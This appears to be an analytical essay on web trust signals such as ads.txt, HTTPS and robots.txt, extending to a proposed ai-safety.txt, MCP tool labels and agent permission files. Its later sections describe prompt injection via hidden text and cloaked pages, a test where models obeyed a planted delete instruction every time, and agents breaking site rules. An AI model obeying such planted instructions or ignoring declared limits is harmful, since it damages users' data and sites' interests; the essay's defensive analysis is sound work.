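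### ads.txt: buyers who refuse unlisted sellers

Advertisers buy much of the ad space on websites through automatic auctions that last milliseconds. When someone opens a page, software offers its ad space to buyers and names the site. Until 2017, buyers couldn't check that name, so a fraudster could offer space on a worthless site as space on CNN and charge more for it. Methbot, a network of automated programs, posed as more than 6,000 well-known publishers and took in $5 million a day, according to figures cited by Bashir, Arshad and colleagues in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*.

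In May 2017 the technical arm of the Interactive Advertising Bureau introduced ads.txt, a file in which a site lists everyone who may sell its advertising space. The recipe site's file might read:

```
google.com, pub-1234567890123456, DIRECT
adnetwork.example, 24680, RESELLER
```

Each line gives the marketplace, the seller's account number there, and whether the site or someone it has authorised controls the account. The buyer's software collects these files in advance. If an offer is labelled as coming from the recipe site but lists an account that isn't in the file, the software doesn't bid. The fraudster can't add the account, because the file is on the recipe site's server. The buyer is therefore checking the fraudster's claim against a statement by the recipe site, which would lose money to the fraud.

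Publishers needed only a few hours to write the file, but most did nothing at first. After 100 days, 13% of the 10,000 most popular domains that sell advertising had one, according to Digiday's *‘It can be good to have a big stick’*. The share rose to 44% between mid-September and the end of October 2017. During those weeks Google, which owned the most popular advertising exchange and buying tool, announced that its products would block sellers missing from a site's file. It also emailed publishers to advise them to update their files "in order to prevent impact to your earnings".

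Some advertisers' agents had also said they would stop buying from sites without a file by the end of the year, and Digiday warns that it is hard to separate the causes. But one firm that works with publishers reported that only 20% of them had the file before Google's announcement, and that all its direct clients had it afterwards. Google did not yet require a file, and sites without one could still sell, but many publishers probably expected that to change. According to Google's *Authorized Digital Sellers*, its buying tool now excludes sites that have no file unless the advertiser chooses otherwise. A missing file therefore counts against a site by default, which is the condition Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on.

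Bashir and colleagues followed the 100,000 most popular sites. Among those that appeared to sell ad space by auction, the share with ads.txt rose from 46.6% in April 2018 to 62.3% a year later. The share was 87% among the top thousand sites and 3% among the bottom thousand. Buyers also became stricter. The share of publishers whose observed ad sales all went through listed sellers rose from 46% to 77%. Wakefield (2025) reports in *Adoption of Supply Chain Transparency Standards in Europe* that at least 72.64% of 2,054 European news publishers had the file by August 2025.

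These figures don't measure fraud. The best evidence on fraud concerns 3ve, a botnet that imitated over 10,000 sites. White Ops, a fraud-detection company, and Google estimated that ads.txt could have stopped 80% of its offers in early 2018, according to AdExchanger's *How Ads.txt Took Down 3ve, As The FBI Took Down Its Creators*. The operators responded by imitating smaller sites that had no file, and some of the fraud may have moved to mobile apps, which ads.txt didn't then cover.

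### How fraudsters got into the list

Other fraudsters found ways to use the file, the simplest of which was to become a listed seller. The operators of a scheme called 404bot sold ad space on invented pages of publishers' sites, working through sellers that the publishers had added to very long ads.txt files without much thought. Integral Ad Science, which sells fraud detection, put the cost to advertisers at $15 million, according to AdExchanger's *By Sneaking Into Ads.txt Files, The 404bot Cost Advertisers $15 Million*. DoubleVerify's *Ads.txt Under Attack* (2025) counts more than 100 schemes that sold counterfeit space through listed resellers. It also describes a network of AI-generated sites that copied lines from the files of real publishers, including CNN. DoubleVerify also sells fraud protection, so it has an interest in a high count.

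Sharing an account is harder to detect. Suppose a respectable sports site lets an unrelated site full of invented stories use its account number with an exchange. The second site lists the number in its own ads.txt, and the basic checks succeed because the account is real. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) found about 79,000 accounts that more than one site listed. Many of these will be innocent, since one company may own several sites. But the study also found misinformation sites using 297 shared accounts in live advertising traffic, and advertisements from 55 reputable brands on such sites.

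They also compared the files with the exchanges' own lists of sellers. On 83% of the misinformation sites and 65% of similarly popular ordinary sites, at least one line named an account the exchange didn't list. The researchers call these account numbers fabricated, but many are probably typing errors or closed accounts, since the rate is also high on ordinary sites.

The exchanges and networks could check more carefully, but they earn a share of every sale. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2024) reports on an effort to notify publishers, advertisers and 644 networks about suspicious shared accounts. Of the networks notified, 81.6% fixed the problem in their own systems, although the researchers had no power to punish anyone. Some networks may not have known about the problem, while others may have feared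 publicity, which counts in the model as a higher chance of exposure.

### HTTPS: browsers that check every visit

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP. Before a browser accepts an HTTPS connection to the recipe site, it requires a certificate in which an organisation called a certificate authority attests that the site's encryption key belongs to example.com. The browser checks the authority's signature on every new connection and shows a full-page warning if it finds a problem. This takes no effort or judgment from the user, so a bad certificate is very likely to be detected. The check does not establish whether the site's owner is honest.

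In 2015, between 30% and 45% of pages opened in Chrome used HTTPS. By about 2020, the share was between 95% and 99%, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Chrome had begun to label unencrypted pages "Not Secure", and the organisation Let's Encrypt had begun to give certificates away. An essay by TinyFish attributes the rise to both changes, but they came so close together that the figures can't show which mattered more.

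HTTPS adoption then stopped growing. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic, and found that many could switch without great difficulty but had never given it attention. A label in the address bar was too weak to change that. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) note in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that users may overlook the label, and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS.

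Google could do this because so few unencrypted sites were left. In an earlier trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, the same rule would have produced far more warnings, and many users might have turned them off or changed browsers. A gatekeeper, like any other recipient of a signal, has to be able to tolerate the consequences of its own rule. Google also phased in its ads.txt rule, first blocking only sellers that a site's file did not authorise and later excluding sites without a file by default.

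### Certificate Transparency: watching the authorities

HTTPS also has a weakness, because a certificate authority can make mistakes or be attacked. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) recounts that Google developed Certificate Transparency after intruders obtained certificates for well-known domains, including its own. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends its contents to a public log. The log's operator returns a signed receipt promising to publish the entry, usually within 24 hours. The authority puts the receipt in the certificate, and Chrome rejects any certificate issued after 30 April 2018 that lacks one.

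The log's operator can't quietly delete an entry. The log condenses each certificate into a short code, then repeatedly combines the codes in pairs until one is left. Changing any entry changes this last code, which outsiders can compare with earlier ones. An operator can still cheat by issuing a receipt and never publishing the certificate. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes this attack and the audits that Google introduced against it.

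Because browsers require receipts, certificate authorities have to take part, as *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) predicted. But the rule took effect gradually. About a third of encrypted connections in traffic at the University of California, Berkeley, carried a receipt, and *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) found no jump when Chrome's rule began. This is probably because older certificates were exempt.

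A public log also helps only if someone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by Cloudflare. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare runs such logs itself, but iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* reports that it admitted failing to watch them properly for its own address. Chrome and Firefox didn't trust Fina, but Microsoft did. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

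### The cases side by side

The table lists robots.txt twice because search engines and AI companies have different reasons to obey it. "Checkable" means the other party can find out whether a claim is true or whether a recipient has honoured a request.

| Signal | Aligned interests | Checkable | Gatekeeper | Legal duty | Clear meaning | Cost to publish | Default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
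| robots.txt, for search | Mostly | Yes, if bots give their names | None | Hardly any | Yes | Minutes | Crawling allowed | Mostly honoured |
| robots.txt, for AI | Seldom | Crawling partly, training no | None | Partly, in the EU | Partly | Minutes, plus upkeep | Crawling allowed; some platforms refuse training | Varies by company |
| P3P | No | Hardly | Internet Explorer, which checked only the form | Laws on deception, little used | Too coarse | Minutes for the short form | Browser blocked many cookies without it | Often false |
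| Do Not Track | No | Hardly | None | None in the US | Disputed | One click | Off, except in Internet Explorer 10 | Ignored |
| Global Privacy Control | No | Partly | None | Yes, in several US states | Yes | One setting | Usually off | Partly honoured |
| security.txt | Yes | Yes, by writing to the contact | None | For some public bodies | Yes | Minutes, then staff time | No file, except on some platforms | Rare |
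| ai.txt | Seldom | Hardly | None | Perhaps, in the EU | No, four formats | Minutes | No file | Hardly used |
| ads.txt | Mostly | Partly | Google and other buyers | None | Yes | A few hours | Google's buying tool excludes sites without it | Widespread, but gamed |
| HTTPS certificates | Mostly | Yes, automatically | Browsers | Seldom | Yes | Often free | Browser warns without one | Nearly universal |

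### Four explanations, tested in pairs

Vague wording can't have been the main obstacle for Do Not Track, because companies kept ignoring it after W3C and EFF offered definitions in 2015. The comparison isn't perfect, because the threat of a federal law had also faded by then. Clear wording does help a recipient that wants to comply, such as an AI company willing to leave a site out of training but not out of search. Cranor concluded in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2012) that standard privacy notices would keep failing users unless they came with real choices and enforcement.

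Weak law explains more of the difference. Companies are now fined for ignoring Global Privacy Control, which is almost the same header as Do Not Track, but it also had a definition from the start, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of law. The sites that removed their opt-out links soon after California raised its threshold are better evidence, since neither the link nor its meaning had changed. But a legal duty is neither sufficient nor necessary, since many sites have ignored Global Privacy Control despite one, and ads.txt and HTTPS spread without a general one. A law can raise p and L, but so can a large customer's refusal.

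Incentives explain the difference best, though not in the simplest way. GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed a total ban in robots.txt when tested, even though AI companies send publishers few visitors and so would seem to have little reason to obey. Bytespider ignored the ban. All three crawlers collect text for AI companies, so their operators presumably give up about as much by obeying. The operators must therefore differ in what they would lose by disobeying, or in how much they care about that loss. The chance of being caught seems to matter, since the crawlers behind ChatGPT's add-ons almost never obeyed robots.txt and hardly any site owner would recognise one.

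Security.txt and ads.txt are also worth comparing because both are short text files with a clear meaning that offer an honest site owner some benefit. Among the 100,000 most popular sites, Findlay and Abdou found security.txt on 1.6% in December 2021, whereas Bashir and colleagues found ads.txt on 19.7% in April 2019, even counting sites that sell no advertising. Only ads.txt had Google as a gatekeeper, but the files also differ in that ads.txt protects income while security.txt creates work. Ads.txt reached 13% of the leading sellers of advertising in its first 100 days, before Google acted. The later jump to 44% is therefore better evidence of Google's influence than the gap between the two files.

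A gatekeeper can also do harm if it doesn't check whether a signal is true. Internet Explorer had as much power over cookies as Google has over advertising, but it accepted cookies from any site whose privacy policy contained the right tokens, without checking whether the policy was accurate. This gave companies a reason to lie. By contrast, Google's software compares a seller's account with a list that the seller doesn't control, and a browser verifies a certificate mathematically. Ads.txt fails mainly in cases this check doesn't cover, because buyers can't tell from the file whether a listed seller is honest.

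A gatekeeper also has to want the signal to work. Google profits when advertisers trust its ad auctions, and browser makers want their users to be safe. TinyFish points out that AI companies would have to enforce a successor to robots.txt against their own crawlers. Cloudflare can block crawlers for its customers, but it doesn't control what companies do with pages they already have.

### When a default helps

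The last explanation is bad defaults. Internet Explorer 10's default gave advertisers a reason to dismiss Do Not Track, and Shoptet's template may have weakened the legal force of Czech opt-outs from AI training. But defaults also produced most of those opt-outs and many of the existing security.txt files. Most people never change a setting, so whoever chooses the default largely decides how many sites or browsers send a signal.

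A default does little damage when the signal states a fact that is true whether or not anyone chose it. If a hosting company turns on HTTPS for all its customers, their connections really are encrypted, and no browser maker asks whether the customers wanted this. Yahoo's default P3P policy didn't meet this condition, because it wasn't necessarily true of its customers' sites.

If a signal is meant to express a choice, sending it by default takes away some of its meaning. Suppose 10% of users object to tracking and only they send the signal. A website operator who receives it then knows that the user objects. If every browser sends it by default, the operator knows only that one user in ten objects. The default also makes honouring the signal far more expensive. Asking everyone to choose avoids both problems, but some people will pick an answer just to dismiss the prompt.

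Defaults on the recipient's side, by contrast, change what publishers gain by taking part without changing what their signals mean. For example, Google's buying tool excludes sites without ads.txt, and Chrome stops before opening an unencrypted page. Such defaults can also take effect very quickly. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published by Google on 3 December, announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning for certificates from authorities that use a particular older type of key. Google could set this deadline without a legislature's approval, and affected sites have just over three months to replace their certificates.

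### Too few cases to be sure

The table's nine rows are too few to separate the effects of seven features. Even if every feature were yes or no, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the table covers at most nine. The rows also aren't independent. Google is a gatekeeper in both of the clear successes, so they may reflect Google's unusual reach more than the effect of gatekeepers in general.

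The choice of cases also favours the gatekeeper explanation. Ads.txt and HTTPS are in the table because they succeeded, and a fair sample would include signals that a large company backed but nobody adopted. P3P is the only such failure here. Formats that nobody noticed are missing. Nottingham remarks that for each standard that caught on, hundreds never did, which suggests that these missing formats are the normal case.

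Adoption may also lead to enforcement, because a company risks less by enforcing a signal that is already popular. Chrome's permission prompt came after nearly all sites had adopted HTTPS, so it can't explain their adoption. Google acted on ads.txt when few sites had the file, but much of the industry already wanted it. A gatekeeper could find out whether enforcement increases adoption by applying a new rule to a random half of sites and comparing the two halves. Google ran a similar test of its HTTPS warning on a small share of Chrome's users, but it measured how often the warnings appeared, not whether websites changed.

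## Can an AI agent rely on a website's claim to be safe?

An AI agent can't rely on the claim alone, because a hostile site can publish it as easily as an honest one. The claim is useful evidence only if something makes hostile sites much less likely than honest ones to publish it. The ai-safety.txt proposal includes one claim that an agent can test itself and a link to a third party's check, but "AI-Safe: true", the claim that would be most useful to an agent, is one of the hardest to verify.

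### Six fields

A complete file for the recipe site would look like this:

```
AI-Safe: true
Injection-Protected: true
Consistent-Rendering: true
Contact: https://example.com/report-a-hole
Last-Verified: 2026-11-15
Attestation: https://verifier.example/records/recipe-site
```

Every field is optional, and an agent may not guess the value of a missing one.

The AI-Safe claim is about authorship and good intent, and Fane forbids sites to make it for comments, forum posts or wiki edits that nobody has reviewed. The format has no way to exempt part of a site, so the owner of a recipe site that allows comments has to review them all, write "false" or move them to another host name. Advertisements raise a similar problem, because an ad network picks them and the owner seldom sees them in advance. A strict reading of the rule would keep many commercial sites from declaring themselves safe.

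Fane doesn't define what counts as "hardened" against prompt injection for Injection-Protected, or name a test for it. One owner might make the claim after filtering every comment for hidden text, and another after glancing through the pages once.

Consistent-Rendering, the promise not to cloak, doesn't rule out hidden instructions. Instructions in white text on a white background are part of the page that everybody receives, so a site could include them and still truthfully declare consistent rendering.

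Contact gives an address for reports of security problems or abuse, and Attestation links to an outside record of verification. Last-Verified gives the date of the last check but not who did it. An owner could have a script update the date every day without checking anything. Unlike security.txt, the file has no expiry date, so each agent has to decide how old a declaration can be.

### "AI-Safe" changes its meaning

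In the first version of the draft (00), which Fane published on 6 July 2026, "AI-Safe: true" meant that a site's content was safe for autonomous agents to consume. Version 01, published 16 days later, replaced this meaning with the claim about authorship and intent. A site may now declare "AI-Safe: true" while serving working examples of prompt injection, as long as it presents them as documented research or reference and also declares "Injection-Protected: false".

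Owners can apply the new definition more honestly because they can know who wrote a page. Whether the page is safe depends partly on the agent that reads it, and an owner can't know how every agent will react. A security researcher's site also needs a way to describe itself truthfully.

The field kept its old name, and the file doesn't record which version of the specification its owner followed, so an agent can't tell whether "AI-Safe: true" is a claim about safety or about authorship. A language model that reads the line without the specification will probably take it to mean that the site is safe, which would be a dangerous mistake on a site that collects prompt injections.

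The draft is one person's submission, and no IETF group has adopted it. Version 01 expires on 23 January 2027, and no later version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. There is no public report of a site that publishes the file or an agent that reads it. Fane asked for an entry in the public register of well-known locations, but IANA's *Well-Known URIs* (2010), as updated on 26 October 2026, doesn't list ai-safety.txt. An entry would be little evidence of the file's quality anyway. Nottingham, the expert who reviews requests for entries, warns in *Well-Known URIs Registration Policy Redux* that registration can make thinly supported proposals for agents look more legitimate than they are.

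### What a declaration is worth

Suppose an agent might visit any of 10,000 sites, 2% of which are hostile. Half of the hostile sites declare themselves safe, because the file is easy to publish and might make an agent less cautious. Only 5% of the honest sites do the same. These figures are invented.

| | Sites | Declare themselves safe, without checks | Declare themselves safe, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
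| Honest | 9,800 | 490 | 490 |
| Hostile | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Chance that a declaring site is hostile | | 100 / 590 = 17% | 2 / 492 = 0.4% |

If nobody checks these claims, a site that declares itself safe has a 17% chance of being hostile, more than eight times the rate among all sites. Only 1.1% of sites that declare nothing are hostile. An agent that preferred declared sites would therefore be more likely to visit a hostile site than an agent that ignored the declarations.

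In the last column, someone checks declarations, so only 1% of hostile sites manage to publish a false one. The probability then falls to 0.4%, a fifth of the rate among all sites, although the honest sites have done nothing different.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds that a declaring site is hostile = odds that any site is hostile × (share of hostile sites that declare ÷ share of honest sites that declare)

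The odds that any site is hostile are 1 to 49. For a site that claims to be safe, these odds are multiplied by the share of hostile sites that publish the claim divided by the share of honest sites that do. Without checks, this ratio is 50% ÷ 5% = 10, so the odds rise to 10 to 49. With checks, it is 1% ÷ 5% = 0.2, so the odds fall to 1 to 245. If hostile and honest sites published the claim at the same rate, the ratio would be 1 and the agent would learn nothing from the claim.

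So the value of the claim depends on the ratio between the rates at which honest and hostile sites publish it, and a designer has to monitor both. If only 0.5% of honest sites took part, a site that made the claim would have a 3.9% chance of being hostile under the same strict checks, about twice the overall rate. A hosting company could raise participation by publishing the file for every customer, but this would raise both rates and push their ratio towards 1.

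The result also depends on the assumed share of hostile pages. Attackers try to get their pages in front of agents, for instance by placing them high in search results, so hostile pages may be more common among those an agent opens than on the web as a whole. If 20% of the pages it opens were hostile, a site that declares itself safe would still have a 4.8% chance of being hostile after the checks.

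Even if only 0.4% of declaring sites are hostile, that may be too many to justify lowering a defence. Suppose an agent saves its user 10 cents' worth of time by not asking for confirmation before a purchase, and a successful attack costs $500. If every hostile site's attack succeeded, skipping confirmation would lose an average of $2 per purchase. It would save money only if fewer than one declaring site in 5,000 were hostile. This supports Fane's rule that agents must not relax their defences solely because of a site's claim. The rule lets an agent relax them when it has other evidence, but that evidence then provides most of the justification.

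### Which claims can an agent check?

| Claim | Can an agent check it? | How | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent-Rendering | Yes | Fetch the page as a browser and as an agent, and compare | Whether the site recognised the test |
| Attestation | Yes | Confirm that the record is about this site and comes from a verifier the agent trusts | How carefully the verifier checked |
| Contact | At a cost | Write to the address and wait for a reply | Whether anyone will fix the problem |
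| Injection-Protected | At a cost | Test agents on the site's pages | How other agents will behave, or the same agents after the pages change |
| AI-Safe: the site wrote or reviewed the content | At a cost, and only partly | Look for comments and other outside material; inspect the site's editorial records | Whether the reviewer read carefully |
| AI-Safe: the site means no harm | No | None | The owner's intentions |
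| Last-Verified | No, unless the attestation confirms it | None | Whether anyone verified anything on that date |

The test of consistent rendering takes little effort, but it is much better at disproving a site's declaration than at confirming it. If the agent's copy of a hotel page contains an instruction that the browser's copy lacks, the declaration is false. If the copies match, the site may still have recognised the agent by its network address or behaviour and served a page without the instruction both times. Harmless differences also complicate the comparison, since advertisements and prices can change between visits.

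An agent's developer could run this test on every site and ignore the file, but the declaration makes a mismatch easier to interpret. Some sites may have good reasons to send agents a simpler page, without menus or pictures. Those reasons don't explain a mismatch on a site that has promised identical content, and Fane tells agents to treat one as strong evidence against the site.

Testing a claim of Injection-Protected takes more work and gives less conclusive results. A tester can disprove the claim by showing that one agent follows a hidden instruction on one page. But even if a hundred agents resist, the next one may not, and somebody may post a comment containing a new hidden instruction an hour after the test.

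### Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol

Agents already receive similar claims about the tools they use. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI agents to other programs, a server offers tools, such as one that searches a mailbox or one that deletes a file. The host, which is the application the user works in, runs the language model and forwards its requests to the server. The server can attach annotations to each tool. "readOnlyHint: true" is a claim that the tool changes nothing, and "destructiveHint: true" is a claim that it may destroy data.

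The Model Context Protocol specification *Tools* (2026) requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Hosts should assume that a tool without annotations can change and destroy data.

The disagreement behind these rules applies equally to ai-safety.txt. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use a label it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The group compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each host decide how much weight to give it.

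The maintainers now suggest asking whether a hint is still useful when the server sending it isn't trusted. A false display name does little harm. But a host would use "readOnlyHint: true" to skip asking the user for permission, and a dishonest server can put that hint on a tool that deletes the user's files. The maintainers add that anyone who needs a guarantee should get it from network controls or from a sandbox, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer.

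A warning is safer to act on than a reassurance. A tool's developer has little to gain by falsely labelling it destructive, and if the label is wrong, the user only has to answer one unnecessary question. Similarly, an agent reading ai-safety.txt has good reason to be more cautious if a site declares "Injection-Protected: false", even if the site is unknown, but no reason to relax its usual precautions if the value is "true".

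### Do hosts use the labels?

Few hosts act on the safety labels attached to tools. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced how 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits handle tool calls. In 39 of them, labelling a tool destructive made no difference. Some always asked the user before running a tool, but 32 of the 41 had no approval step by default. Only Codex CLI, a coding agent, used the labels to decide whether to ask.

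An accurate label often gives no protection. Yao and colleagues connected a note-deleting tool, correctly labelled destructive, to four developer kits. The text that the models read contained a planted instruction to delete an extra note. The models tried to delete that note 180 times and succeeded every time.

Many servers don't provide labels at all. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools on a random sample of servers had no annotations. Each server with tools had annotated either all of them or none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found destructiveHint on 65.8% of 98,291 tools. A single publisher with a great many tools explains at least part of the difference. Most of these destructiveHint labels were meaningless because the same tools were also labelled read-only, which already implies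 that they can't destroy anything. Only 3.1% of all the tools were labelled as able to destroy something.

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every host asked the user before a tool call unless the annotations marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive. They paired each of 25 applications with each destructive tool in their sample. At present, the tool would run without anyone's approval in 60.7% of these pairs, and the new rule would reduce that share to 5.4%. It would also interrupt users more often over harmless tools. For harmless tools whose names or descriptions looked destructive, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

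The remaining 5.4% comes from destructive tools labelled harmless. After adding tools that their first search had missed, the researchers put the share at 10.6% or more across all 41 hosts. Some of these labels may be fair, because the AI models that classified the tools counted some reversible actions as destructive. Most of the rest are probably mistakes, since developers currently gain almost nothing from a false label. If hosts adopted the new rule, a false label would spare a tool's users constant questions, giving developers much the same temptation that Internet Explorer created with P3P.

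### Descriptions that don't match the code

Each tool also has a description in ordinary language. The model chooses tools by these descriptions and can't see the code behind them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions with the code for tools from 2,214 servers. They report mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%) and at least one mismatch on 35% of the servers.

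The most common fault, in 35.4% of the mismatches, was a description of something the code didn't do. One tool for a cryptocurrency exchange was described as asking for the user's explicit approval before submitting an order, but the code submitted the order without asking. In about a quarter of the cases, the main problem was an effect missing from the description. For example, a tool described as converting PDF files locally uploaded them to an outside service.

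These figures probably overstate the problem because of base rates, as in the example of the 10,000 sites. People had checked 400 tools and found 203 of them sound. The researchers' program wrongly flagged 8 of those 203, or 3.9%. Far more than half of all tools are sound, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If the program made errors at the same rates on the whole collection, about 600 of its 1,907 mismatches would be false alarms, and the true share of mismatches would be nearer 7%.

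That is still a lot of wrong descriptions, and most of them needn't involve deceit. Developers describe features they plan to add, or change the code and forget to update the text. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers and found 3,449 cases in which the description of a value that a tool accepts didn't match the code or the formal definition. The risk to an agent is the same whether the developer lied or forgot, because a missing approval step will let an unwanted order through in both cases.

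### Content that only machines see

Researchers have shown that cloaking works on AI services. According to the trade publication webhosting.today (2026), the security company SPLX served a made-up page only to the crawlers behind ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity in October 2025, and both services repeated its contents as fact. The site identified the crawlers by their user-agent string alone. Two months earlier, a researcher at JFrog, another security company, had described sites that give agents a page with hidden instructions and give people a page that looks identical but lacks them. Both were demonstrations, so they don't show how often attackers do this. Palo Alto Networks has reported prompt injection on real web pages.

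An attacker could do something similar without cloaking by altering a file that people never open. Webhosting.today found llms.txt on the sites of 110 hosting companies in June 2026. None of the companies had signed the file or published a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. An intruder could add a false support number or a link to a malicious download, and an agent might pass it on as the company's own advice. The publication found no case of this, and Common Crawl's search had found hardly any injections in such files.

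The ai-safety.txt format shares this weakness. Fane recommends fetching the file over HTTPS, which stops someone on the network from altering it but doesn't help if an intruder controls the server. When an honest site is hacked, its safety declaration stays in place, and the intruder can add one if it was missing. An attacker could also hide instructions in the file's comments. Fane requires agents to ignore comments, but to be sure they do, a developer should have ordinary code extract the six values and never pass the raw text to the language model.

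Plugins could make the declarations unreliable even without an attack. Search-marketing plugins had generated 28 of the 110 llms.txt files. If a plugin published "AI-Safe: true" by default, the declaration would indicate that owners had reviewed their content, even though some had never looked at it.

### The case for publishing the file anyway

An honest declaration of authorship would give agents information they now lack. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out that web pages have no standard way to state where their content came from or how closely people supervised it. An agent can't easily tell an expert's article from a page a content farm generated. If a well-known newspaper declared that its articles were reviewed but its comments were not, this would help an agent decide which text to treat with more suspicion. The newspaper's reputation would make the claim believable. But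 the newspaper would need two host names to make this declaration in Fane's format.

A contact address is useful even when nothing else in the file is, because using it doesn't require trusting the site's claims. Someone who finds a prompt injection in the recipe site's comments can report it, and the owner can delete the comment before another agent reads it. But security.txt already provides an address for such reports, so an owner who only wants to be reachable doesn't need a second file.

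The strongest argument is that a public commitment can create liability. Suppose a furniture shop shows people a 14-day return period but tells agents it is 60 days, so that the agents recommend its sofas. Without a declaration, the shop might argue that it never promised to show software the same page as people. If it has published "Consistent-Rendering: true", a customer who saved both versions has evidence of a specific false statement. A regulator could treat that as deception, as the FTC has done with false statements in written privacy policies. AI-Safe would be much harder to use this way, because the customer would have to prove what the shop intended.

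Liability only deters businesses that a court can find. Someone who runs a fake hotel site under a stolen name has no more to fear from a false declaration than from the fraud itself. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore reduce false claims by ordinary companies tempted to manipulate agents, but would hardly reduce those by criminals. It may also discourage honest owners from publishing the file. As long as agents treat sites with the file no better than other sites, a careful lawyer would tell the recipe site's owner to leave it out, since it creates a legal risk and brings no visitors.

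## Will AI agents keep to the limits that websites declare?

A crawler that ignores robots.txt copies a page, but an AI agent that ignores a site's limits can place an order, post a review in its user's name or delete an account. Robots.txt can't express most limits on such actions, because its rules apply to web addresses. For example, a shop's owner may let an agent fill a basket but want a person to approve the payment, and both steps can happen at the same address.

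Several groups have proposed files that state which actions agents may take on a website. There is little evidence yet on how agents would treat these files, but in tests with simpler rules, agents have often read a site's rules and then broken them.

### A permissions file

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes agent-permissions.json, a file in which a site lists what agents may do on its pages. The file sits under /.well-known/, but a page can link to its own version, which overrides the site-wide one.

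Suppose that the recipe site now sells baking equipment and accepts comments. Apart from a short block of metadata, its file might read:

```
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "click_element", "selector": ".no-agent", "allowed": false },
  { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#comment", "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
  { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#order", "allowed": true,
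    "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
],
"action_guidelines": [
  { "directive": "MUST NOT",
    "description": "Review a recipe that your user has not cooked." }
],
"api": [
  { "type": "openapi", "endpoint": "https://api.example.com/openapi.yaml",
    "description": "Recipe search" }
]
```

A selector is a pattern that web designers already use to pick out parts of a page. Here ".no-agent" matches everything the owner has given that label, such as the button that deletes an account, and agents may not click anything it matches. They may post up to ten comments an hour, and they may place an order only after a person has confirmed it.

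The guideline about reviews is in ordinary English because no selector could express it. The last entry points to an API, which lets a program search the recipes directly instead of clicking through pages designed for people. Marro and colleagues want agents to use APIs where they exist, because APIs break less often and are easier for sites to monitor.

### What code can enforce

Many agents control a browser through a driver, a program that turns the model's decision to click a button into an actual click. The driver can check the website's rules before it acts. If the model decides to delete an account and a rule forbids it, the driver blocks the action, even if the model misunderstood the rule or never saw it. Marro and colleagues wrote a software library that supports such checks.

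Some guidelines depend on facts that no driver can check, such as whether the user has cooked the Christmas cake. The library therefore puts guidelines into the model's prompt and leaves the model to interpret them. Marro and colleagues accept that this can't guarantee compliance, and they give no figures for how often models follow the guidelines.

| Part of the file | What applies it | What can go wrong |
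|---|---|---|
| Permitted and forbidden clicks | The driver | The owner redesigns the page and the selector no longer matches |
| Rate limit | The driver | Each agent counts only its own actions, so 1,000 agents could post 10,000 comments an hour |
| Human confirmation | The driver, which pauses and asks | The user approves without reading |
| Guidelines | The language model | The model misreads or disregards them |
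| API pointer | The agent's planning software | The interface lacks a function, so the agent goes back to the page |

The driver also controls only the actions that pass through it. An agent that can write and run its own programs might bypass it by sending the order straight to the shop's server. The file is also still a voluntary signal, because the driver belongs to the agent's developer and the site's owner relies on the developer to install the check.

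### Who would gain from compliance?

Many sites now refuse any visitor that seems automated, or show it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Marro and colleagues argue that a permissions file would let these sites admit agents that follow the rules and concentrate on blocking the others. Developers would comply because their agents would be blocked less often. Complying would also take little effort once popular libraries checked the file by default, since developers would have to change the settings to ignore it.

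The argument works best for a site that earns money when a visitor completes a task. If the recipe site makes $5 on a cake tin, it makes the same $5 when an agent places the order. But if it also earns 2 cents in advertising each time a person opens a recipe, it earns nothing when an agent reads the recipe to its user, even if the agent keeps to the site's limits. Marro and colleagues concede that sites funded by advertising may prefer to charge agents for access.

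Even some shops don't want agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* lists Amazon, along with WhatsApp and the *New York Times*, among the platforms whose terms now restrict automated access. Besides selling goods, Amazon sells advertising on its shopping pages and chooses which products customers see first. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product bypasses both the advertising and Amazon's ordering of products.

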